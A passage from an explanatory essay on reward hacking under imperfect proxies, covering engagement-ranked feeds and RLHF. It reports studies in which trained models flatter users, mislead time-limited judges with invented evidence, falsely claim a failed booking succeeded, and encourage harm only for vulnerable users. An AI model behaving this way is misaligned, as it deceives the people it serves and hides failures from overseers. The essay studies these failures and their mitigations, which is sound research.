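| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings were normally distributed, a random tweet from the engagement-based feed would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time, but users would prefer it only about 52% of the time. Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based feed. The ranking therefore increased usage and made the feed considerably angrier, while users liked its tweets only slightly more.

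With the chronological feed as the base policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whether the ranking counts as reward hacking depends on the true reward. If the true reward is how much users want the tweets they see, the ranking narrowly avoids counting as reward hacking, since the overall rating rose. It does count if only political tweets are considered, or if the true reward includes how people regard their political opponents.

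Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each participant most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side, and less hostile because it removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore correct one fault in the proxy and introduce another. This feed drew on only about 20 tweets, roughly half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected, so a real service might do better.

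The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they answered a questionnaire after every tweet, which people don't normally do. Labelling the tweets' content again with GPT-4 gave similar results, which makes it less likely that readers' own politics explain the findings about tone. Lasting effects are less certain. A 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between parties over periods from two weeks to three months. That result is compatible with the audit, which asked how people felt immediately after reading a tweet. Neither study could measure how ranking changes what people write.

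### When longer sessions mean lower welfare

People don't always do what they would choose on reflection, so they can spend more time on a service without valuing it more. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the user with a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps and hopes the host won't refill it. They show mathematically how a platform can harm users, even if its operators want only to make them happy, if it infers what users want from what they do.

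Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two selves. The forward-looking self's preferences count as the user's real ones. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, with probability *p*, moves on to the next one before the forward-looking self can decide to leave. They call *p* the content's *moreishness*. After each item, the forward-looking self is still interested with probability *q*. An item is worth *v* on average while that interest lasts and nothing afterwards. For each item, the user gives up *W*, the value of what they could be doing instead.

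A session therefore has a part that the user wants, lasting 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and a part in which the user is stuck, lasting *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Adding them gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the forward-looking self decides not to visit. Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9. The user wants 10 items on average and gains 0.5 from each, so welfare would be 5 without the impulsive self. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish.

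| Moreishness (p) | Average session, in items | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Sessions get longer until the user suddenly leaves, and just before that welfare is almost zero. The platform could also have reached an average of 14 items by offering better material. If *p* stayed at 0 and the user's interest lasted for 14 items instead of 10, welfare would be 7 rather than 1. A company that records only average session length can't tell which of the two changes made sessions longer.

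Moreishness isn't always bad, because the items people find hard to resist may also be better. Suppose each item's value rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to 0 when *p* is about 0.9. Session length rises throughout, from 10 items to 11 and then to about 18.6. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in welfare's counterpart with reward models. Here it happens without random error or unfamiliar answers, because the proxy counts the minutes people regret in the same way as the minutes they want.

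Measuring whether users come back would help, but only to a limited extent. In this model, users return as long as their welfare is above zero, whether it is 5 or 0.1. In practice, users differ, so a platform would see some leave before others.

The model also assumes that the reflective self is right. People may say in a survey that they want documentaries because they would like to be the sort of person who watches them, and then enjoy the comedy they actually watch. Twitter's longer sessions and lower ratings for political tweets are what we would expect if the impulsive self had more control, but they don't prove that this is the cause.

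### YouTube and extreme content

The most familiar accusation against engagement optimisation is that YouTube led viewers towards extreme political videos by maximising watch time. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) tracked comments across 349 channels and found that many people who commented on far-right videos had earlier commented on milder channels. This shows that people's viewing changed, but not that recommendations caused the change. When the researchers examined the recommendations, they could reach far-right videos through recommended channels but not through recommended videos.

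Later studies gave the algorithm a smaller role. According to Milli and colleagues' summary of these studies, viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, which suggests that many were looking for such material. YouTube makes the same argument and adds that "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules, is no more engaging on average than other videos.

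Neither point settles what a system trained purely on watch time would do. YouTube began to demote borderline videos in 2019, and says that this led to a 70% drop in American watch time from recommendations of those videos to non-subscribers. Studies of viewing after that date therefore describe a system that people had already corrected. A subscription may also result from an earlier recommendation, since people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

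The claim about averages doesn't settle which videos rank highest. In the example from Section 2, quarrels had a shorter average watch time than ordinary videos but made up most of the longest viewings. Flat-earth videos could likewise bore nearly everyone but keep a few people watching longer than anything else would. A recommender that personalises well would show the videos to those people, and a survey of average viewers would barely detect it.

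The evidence is compatible with the algorithm having a limited effect, concentrated among people already inclined to watch extremist videos. That effect may still matter a great deal to them and to others. The evidence doesn't support the claim that the algorithm turns large numbers of uninterested viewers into extremists.

### Do larger recommenders make it worse?

More capable networks raise engagement. Covington and Adams reported that deeper networks improved both stages of YouTube's system, the second of which predicted watch time at the time. Newer *generative recommenders* treat a user's history as a sequence, as a language model treats text, and predict what comes next. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) built versions with up to 1.5 trillion parameters. They found that prediction quality improved steadily as training computation grew about a thousandfold,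 and the platform's main engagement measure rose by 12.4% in a live test. Most of a recommender's parameters are usually in lookup tables for individual items and users, so its parameter count isn't comparable with a language model's.

Companies have since put similar systems into wide use. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, measures the system's improvement partly by time spent in the app, which rose by less than 1%. In January 2026 X released the code for a feed that, according to PPC Land, replaces hand-made features with a transformer based on the Grok language model. All of these headline results or scores are forms of engagement, so they show that larger or more modern networks are better at raising the proxy, but they provide little evidence about whether users are better off.

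The effect of model size is probably limited for users with long histories. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) points out that the best predictors of engagement are often simple averages, such as how often a person has engaged with similar posts and how often other people have engaged with this one. Complicated models help most when there is little history. Even a simple model will recommend another video of a quarrel to someone who has watched 200 of them to the end. A larger model might do more harm to a new user, because it can infer from a few clicks that they find quarrels hard to resist.

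Better prediction can also help or harm, depending on which posts it identifies. On the earlier scale, a like earns 1 point and a comment earns 30. Suppose a small network can't distinguish the posts that will make a particular user comment, and predicts a 2% chance of a comment on each post.

| Post | Small network's score | Large network's prediction of a comment | Large network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
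| Friend's holiday photo (10% chance of a like) | 0.70 | 1% | 0.40 |
| Political provocation (5% chance of a like) | 0.65 | 6% | 1.85 |

The small network ranks the photo first, while the large one, which predicts this user's behaviour more accurately, ranks the provocation first. For another user, the large network might predict that the photo would start a long conversation with an old friend, and move it up. The weights are the same in both cases, but only the second user would welcome the most predictable way of getting them to comment.

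Scaling could also improve the proxy. If a service enlarges the model that predicts survey answers, the score should follow those answers more closely. Enlarging only the model that predicts watch time or comments makes the system better at raising the score without changing what the score measures. Public reports rarely separate these effects, and companies tend to change weights, data and network design together.

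X's recommender system is also becoming harder for outsiders to investigate. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier versions of the code directly showed special treatment of Elon Musk's posts. In the newer version, a transformer controls which posts are selected, so researchers can learn much less from reading the code about what the system will promote.

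No public study appears to have varied the size of a recommender while holding its proxy fixed and measuring users' welfare. The Twitter audit compares one ranking system with none, and the accounts from Facebook and YouTube describe changes to the proxy. These sources are good evidence that engagement can be a poor guide to what people want, but they can't show whether a network ten times larger would widen the gap between the two.

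A company could test the effect of the predictor's size with methods it already uses, by randomly assigning users to a small or a large predictor with the same events, weights and candidate videos, then comparing engagement, survey answers and return visits over several months. This would miss the response of publishers like BuzzFeed, who write for the whole platform and wouldn't change their posts for a small test group. To measure their response, the company would have to run the two systems in separate countries or communities, where creators mostly reach people who use the same system.

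## What changes when the training signal is a human judgement?

Human judgements can reflect things that behavioural signals such as clicks and watch time miss. For example, someone might watch a video to the end and then give it two stars. This is why YouTube added surveys and why developers of language models pay people to compare answers. But a judge can be mistaken, and training then rewards whatever caused the mistake.

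### Two gaps

A reward model trained on human judgements can fail in two ways. It can mispredict what the judge prefers, or it can correctly predict that the judge will prefer something they would reject if fully informed. I will call these the *prediction gap* and the *judgement gap*. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines three scores with these gaps between them: what the training software rewards, what a person with limited time approves, and what is correct.

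Suppose two answers to a medical question read equally well, but one of them backs up wrong advice with a study that doesn't exist. Few judges look the study up, and 70% prefer that answer. Developers usually turn comparisons into rewards with a formula that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used for short video clips:

P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

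Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options. If P is 0.7, the difference between the rewards is log(0.7/0.3), so the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer 0.85 higher. With 100 judgements of such a pair, the estimate could fall anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.3 by chance. With 10,000, the range shrinks to between 0.8 and 0.9. The extra labels narrow the prediction gap, which makes the reward model more likely to score the wrong answer higher.

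The gold-model experiments in Section 6 can't detect this problem, because the gold model both supplied the labels and served as the true reward. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They describe the mismatch between labels and actual human intent as another source of overoptimisation, as when labellers choose options that only appear to match what they want. Their finding that a larger reward model postpones the fall in true reward therefore concerns the prediction gap. With a judgement gap, human ratings can keep rising while the true reward falls, so a developer who monitors the ratings won't see the problem.

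### Recognising what nobody wrote down

The original case for human feedback was that people can often recognise good behaviour they can't specify. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to train simulated robots and Atari players without a reward formula. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, which covered less than 1% of the agents' behaviour.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) contrasts this with a reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing, which produced a less elegant flip. In the driving game Enduro, where players normally score by overtaking, human judges taught a policy to stay level with the other cars. In some games, policies trained on human feedback did better at the original task than policies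 trained on the game's own reward, because people gave more useful guidance along the way.

Judges can also revise what they count as good when they see something new. A formula for average velocity gives cars a high score every time they block an on-ramp. A person who watched the queue grow would probably object the first time, without having been told to look for it. This works only if people see the policy's current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training and found that this stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

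### Errors that more labels don't remove

Christiano and colleagues built their reward model on the assumption that judges answered at random 10% of the time. This is a reasonable way to account for accidental errors, such as a slip of the finger, but not for mistakes that most judges make in the same direction.

If each judge's score for an answer contains an error of their own and an error that all the judges share, the average of k judges has an error variance of

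σ_shared² + σ_own² / k

Hiring more judges shrinks only the second term. When the majority vote decides, more judges can even make the wrong choice more likely. The table shows how often the majority picks the worse of two answers, assuming that judges vote independently.

| Chance that one judge picks the worse answer | Majority of 5 judges | Majority of 101 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | under 0.01% |
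| 60% | 68% | 98% |

A larger panel almost always reaches the result that most people would reach individually, even when most people fall for a trick and that result is wrong.

Shared tastes can have the same effect as shared mistakes. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, the researcher Nathan Lambert describes how Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025 with a second-place score on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. An experimental version earned that score. It was tuned for the site's voters and gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released had a more reasonable tone and later ranked far lower.

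### Sycophancy

The best-studied shared error is a preference for agreement. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's false belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

All five assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it, and harsher feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants used that poet's name in their analysis, although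 they could name the right poet if asked.

To find out whether human judges had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model predicted the judges' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But judges also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

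One objection to this kind of evidence is that agreeing with a user is often correct, as when the user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to label each user's claim in three datasets of human choices, with labels such as valid, invalid and contested. They then used the model to rate how far each answer agreed with the claim.

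| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of the site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, judges chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Part of that preference was legitimate, since it was often largest where the user's claim was valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that people generally reward flattery.

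The datasets differed most when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In these cases, Chatbot Arena judges favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment judges slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Sycophancy in the labels therefore depends on who judges, what they judge and what they think their job is. Someone who has just asked for advice about a quarrel with a friend may vote for the answer that takes their side, whereas an annotator reading the same exchange has no stake in the quarrel.

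A weak preference can still have a large effect, because training pushes in the same direction thousands of times. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by using AI judges to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on written marking guides that emphasised either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. A language model wrote the guides without any mention of sycophancy, yet the one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 10 training steps, guides that emphasised a value produced inappropriate agreement 0.34 percentage points more often than guides that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps the difference was 2.95 points, and it was positive for all 20 values.

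The effect is still modest, and the researchers had picked those 20 values because judges who used them tended to favour sycophantic answers. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that optimisation can enlarge a slight preference for agreement, but not how often this happens by accident.

Sharma and colleagues also optimised against the preference model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Best-of-n selection with n up to 32 reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but reinforcement learning increased the tendency to flatter work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

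### When the false answer is well written

Crude sycophancy is easier to reject, so Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write convincing defences of them. They used a preference model to choose the best of 4,096 attempts, then compared the chosen defences with truthful corrections.

The Claude 2 preference model scored the polished falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the correction gave no explanation and hadn't been through any selection. Against corrections that explained why the user was wrong, the falsehoods usually lost, but they still won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up and didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so their errors came from being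 unable to tell which response was true, rather than from vanity.

Selecting answers with a judge that doesn't always prefer the truth removes less of the falsehood than it should. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and kept the answer the judge rated highest. About 75% of the answers chosen by the Claude 2 preference model were sycophantic, whereas about 25% would have been with a judge that always preferred the truth.

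### Work that the judge can't see

A human judge can assess only what is on the screen, just as a unit test covers only what its writer thought to check. In one of OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a simulated robot had to grasp an object while people judged it through a single camera. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The robot could learn this without knowing that anyone was watching, because the judges preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and hovering in front of an object is easier than picking it up. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

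With text and code, the part hidden from a judge is usually the work needed to check the answer. Wen and colleagues studied this with two tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered two-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens (a token is roughly a short word) and argued for its choice. A 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs to solve competition problems. Thirty-five people recruited online judged the answers; they could read the story and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged the programs; they could run the code and had ten minutes for each program.

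| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judges' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The judges approved more of the work after training, although the models had barely become more accurate. Random guessing on a two-choice question is wrong half the time, so the judges in the first row ended up doing worse than chance. They had done little better than chance before training, since three minutes is not long to search a story of that length.

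The trained model defended its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed whatever tests the student judges thought of. Wen and colleagues had designed the reward for the coding task to imitate these judges, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The judges' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with passing the two easiest tests but only 0.49 with passing the full set, so they tracked the easy tests more closely than they tracked correctness.

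Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast serious doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the model. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Neither the policy nor the reward model could identify the right answer, so training could reward little besides a persuasive tone. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

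They then reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer Llama model that could read a text that long, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling, so the change of model accounts for part of the difference.

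The faults undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF led these models to mislead people, at least for the questions about stories. People still approved more wrong answers, but because of the faults, the experiment accidentally shows what training does when a reward depends on evidence that the judge never sees. The case is less clear for the programs. Chandna and colleagues found that the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions, and that a tight limit on program length might have encouraged dense code, but they didn't repeat that experiment. They also didn't repeat the human study for either task, so we don't know whether the corrected model would also have made people worse judges.

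### Answers that act on the judge

An answer can also raise its score by changing what the judge believes, wants or does next. A formula for average velocity can't be influenced this way. A service can similarly shift watch time by giving people new habits, but a conversational assistant can address one person's doubts directly.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the user asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The trained model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to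 travel because of the weather.

The lie about the booking exploits what the user can't see. The remark about the weather instead changes what the user wants, so an assistant that can't deliver a ticket may still earn a good rating. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the rest of the conversation higher if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, but the incentive it isolates is real, because a rating given today can't reflect harm that appears next year.

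They also asked what happens when most users give sensible feedback. In a setting that resembled therapy, they made some users gullible and dependent on the model. These users rewarded it for encouraging whatever they were tempted to do, including drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation. It encouraged them and gave the other users appropriate advice.

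A simple calculation shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose each user rates an answer 1 or −1, and the vulnerable 2% like encouragement while everyone else likes sound advice.

| Policy | Vulnerable users | Everyone else | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for all | −1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Encouragement for all | 1 | −1 | −0.96 |
| Encouragement for the vulnerable only | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

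A model that can't tell the two groups apart gets its best rating by giving everyone sound advice, but one that can will get a slightly higher rating by harming the smaller group. This is one way a more capable policy could do harm under a proxy that was safe for a weaker one. However, Williams and colleagues didn't compare model sizes, and a model with 8 billion parameters already told the groups apart and harmed the smaller one.

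Such behaviour is also hard to find. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows how training responds to exploitable feedback but doesn't measure how many people give such feedback. Williams and colleagues argue that a small fraction of users is enough for training to exploit it. Their booking result doesn't depend on that assumption, because no user could see the error.

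### The GPT-4o update

Something similar, though much milder, happened to a product in 2025. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Lambert gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The model congratulated the user on "stepping into something very big."

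OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A modest change in the weights can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the main reward scores the honest answer 1 point higher, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 10%, the honest answer wins by 0.7 points. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. Only the weights have changed, and each signal may be useful by itself. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

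Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning always raises whichever part of the reward is easiest to raise. That would explain why the added signal had so much influence, but OpenAI has not published the measurements that would test it.

OpenAI's checks before release were judgements too, and they disagreed. In Lambert's summary, ordinary users in a trial preferred the new version and the offline benchmarks looked good, but expert testers felt that something was off. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy, so OpenAI had no number for the testers' concern, and it went with the favourable results. This looks like the judgement gap in practice, because people who compared answers one at a time liked what people with more experience of the model found wrong.

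The episode provides little evidence about model size, because OpenAI's explanation concerns the reward. Changing how the ratings counted toward the reward was enough to make an existing product noticeably worse within one update.

### Does a larger model flatter more?

Early evidence suggested that sycophancy grows with model size. Perez and colleagues reported this in 2022, using multiple-choice questions in which users first introduced themselves as people with a certain view. Sharma and colleagues' results fitted that trend poorly. GPT-4 was the least swayed of their five assistants when users suggested an answer, though they compared products from different companies, not different sizes of one model.

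Newer models differ widely in how often they fail to challenge a claim that calls for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them on nearly 3,300 messages designed to invite agreement, and found failure rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o.

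Opus, the top model in its range at the time, did not do badly here, which is evidence against the idea that size alone still produces sycophancy. A developer can evidently train a highly capable model to disagree with people. But as with the hacking rates in Section 4, companies train their models differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. The messages and profiles were also synthetic, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

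A profile of a different person changed the rate very little, so extra text alone does not explain the effect of the user's own profile. The models used information about the user to predict what that user would like to hear. An assistant that remembers its users has more of this information, whatever the size of its model.

### The judge's own capacity

Earlier sections distinguished the policy's capacity from the reward model's. Human feedback adds a third capacity, which is how much the judge can understand and check in the time available. Developers can make both networks a thousand times larger without increasing the judge's capacity.

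Making a reward model larger may do little to improve how well it predicts ordinary comparisons. Sharma and colleagues' 23-feature statistical model predicted the judges' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, while a preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was correct about 72% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates what the simpler model can do alone, because GPT-4 supplied its features. Still, the similar results suggest that much of the remaining 28% is disagreement between judges, which no amount of added capacity would predict.

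A more capable policy is also used for work that is harder to judge. Suppose a small model writes short programs, 20% of which contain a serious mistake, and reviewers catch 90% of those mistakes. A larger model writes long programs, only 10% of which contain a serious mistake, but reviewers catch just 30% of them. Although the larger model is wrong half as often, reviewers miss a serious mistake in 7% of its programs, compared with 2% of the small model's.

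Giving a model harder tasks without improving its reviewers also changes its incentives. If the share of mistakes that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 30%, far fewer of the mistakes the model learns to avoid will raise its reward, while clear formatting and a confident explanation will raise it as much as before. This can happen even if the larger model is no more inclined to deceive than a smaller one.

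Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were enough to produce the misleading answers and false bookings described above, so these failures do not require a very large model. No study covered here trained policies of several sizes on the same human judgements and then checked the results against the truth. The closest evidence is Wang's experiment with AI judges in Section 6, where the judge's quality mattered far more than the policy's size. If people resemble those judges, the danger grows mainly when tasks become too hard for them to assess.

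### A correction for bad metrics, or a reward for looking good?

One argument for human feedback is that people have repeatedly noticed problems that a metric missed. Viewers told YouTube that they disliked videos they had clicked on, and a person could see that a backflip was clumsy when the formula for it did not register this. Even the GPT-4o episode partly supports this argument, since the expert testers noticed the problem before any benchmark did. Without some human judgement, a developer cannot find out that a proxy has gone wrong.

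Critics reply that optimisation replaces what people want with what people approve of, and that the two differ most where mistakes do the most harm. A formula's failures are often easy to see, such as cars standing still on a ramp, but a policy trained on human approval fails in ways that people approve of, so their judgements don't reveal the failure. Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't solve this, because someone has to tell the judge what to value, and a request for supportive answers can turn into a rule against contradicting the user.

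The evidence favours the defenders where judges can see the relevant facts and have time to use them. The clearest case is Chandna and colleagues' rerun, which kept a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences, the kind of signal critics distrust. Accuracy rose by 23 percentage points once the reward model and the policy were both given the story. When the story was cut, the policy learned almost nothing from the same kind of signal about which answer was right.

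The evidence favours the critics when the rating is immediate and comes from the person the answer is meant to please. A traveller gives a booking a thumbs-up before reaching the airport and finding out whether it exists. If the simulated users had rated the assistant at the check-in desk, the false confirmations would have been rated the worst answers in the training data.

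## What limits the harm, and does it still work with larger models?

Developers can limit how much they optimize a policy for a flawed proxy, or make the proxy harder to exploit. Each remedy relies on an assumption about the proxy's errors, and that assumption may become more or less accurate as models get larger.

### Early stopping and KL penalties

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the true reward falls. The developer saves versions of the policy during training, asks people or a stronger judge to score samples from each, and keeps the version with the highest score. This works only if the scores drop when the true reward does, and it gives up any improvement beyond that version.

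During training, a KL penalty with a strength β of 0.1 subtracts 0.3 from the reward of an answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The method assumes that a policy close to its starting point can't exploit the proxy much. The heavy-tail theorem in Section 2 shows that this is not always true.

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier, at a gold score that a run without a penalty would also have passed through. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance without raising the gold score, so the gap between them widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each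 update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. That limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

A strong enough penalty can prevent the fall, but it can also limit how much the policy improves. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation but left the policy with a clearly lower gold score than other methods reached.

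Limits on KL divergence may transfer between policy sizes better than limits on training steps. Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at almost the same divergence, so a limit chosen for the smaller one would have suited the larger. A step limit might not have, because the larger policy diverged more slowly. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment, by contrast, the largest policy peaked after the fewest steps. A larger reward model moves the peak to a higher divergence, so a limit chosen for a smaller reward model may stop training too soon.

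### Quantilizers

A KL limit restricts the average change in a policy, but it can still let a very rare action become far more common. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter rule, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from, say, the top 10% instead of taking the highest-ranked one.

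Sampling only from the top 10% of actions makes no action more than 10 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If costs are never negative, the expected cost is then at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, however wrong the proxy is. For the top 1%, the factor is 100, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

The heavy-tail example shows how this differs from a KL limit. The policy in that example raised the probability of certain answers from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% has a larger divergence, 2.3 nats, but it could raise the probability of those answers to at most one in 100 billion.

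Best-of-10 has the same cap, since ten draws can't make any answer more than ten times as likely. But the quantilizer gets more proxy reward for the same worst-case harm. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of 10. Taylor proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm.

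The guarantee weakens when the system chooses repeatedly. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten steps, each of which a person would take one time in ten. A person would complete the plan once in 10 billion attempts. A quantilizer that picks each step from the top 10% by proxy score would complete it every time if the harmful step made up exactly that 10%. One that picks whole plans from the top 10% would complete it at most once in a billion attempts, but it would have to rank complete plans in advance.

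A more capable model may be better at finding harmful actions with high proxy scores, which would bring the actual harm closer to the cap but not above it. The choice of trusted distribution matters more than the model's capability. If developers use a language model's own behaviour as the trusted distribution, and the model already exploits the tests on 5% of tasks, selecting from the top 10% by proxy score could raise the rate to 50%.

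### Restricting the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues limit how often a policy reaches situations that are rare under the base policy. They measure the correlation *r* between the proxy and true rewards only over what the base policy does, with later steps counting for less. Even if *r* is 0.8, the two rewards can be unrelated in situations that the base policy never reaches.

They prove that

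true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are changes from the base policy's average, in standard deviations under the base policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. Each pair of situation and action has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

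The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. The error has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and a policy at a given χ² can raise the average error by at most √χ² times that standard deviation. The rest of the proxy's gain must come from the true reward.

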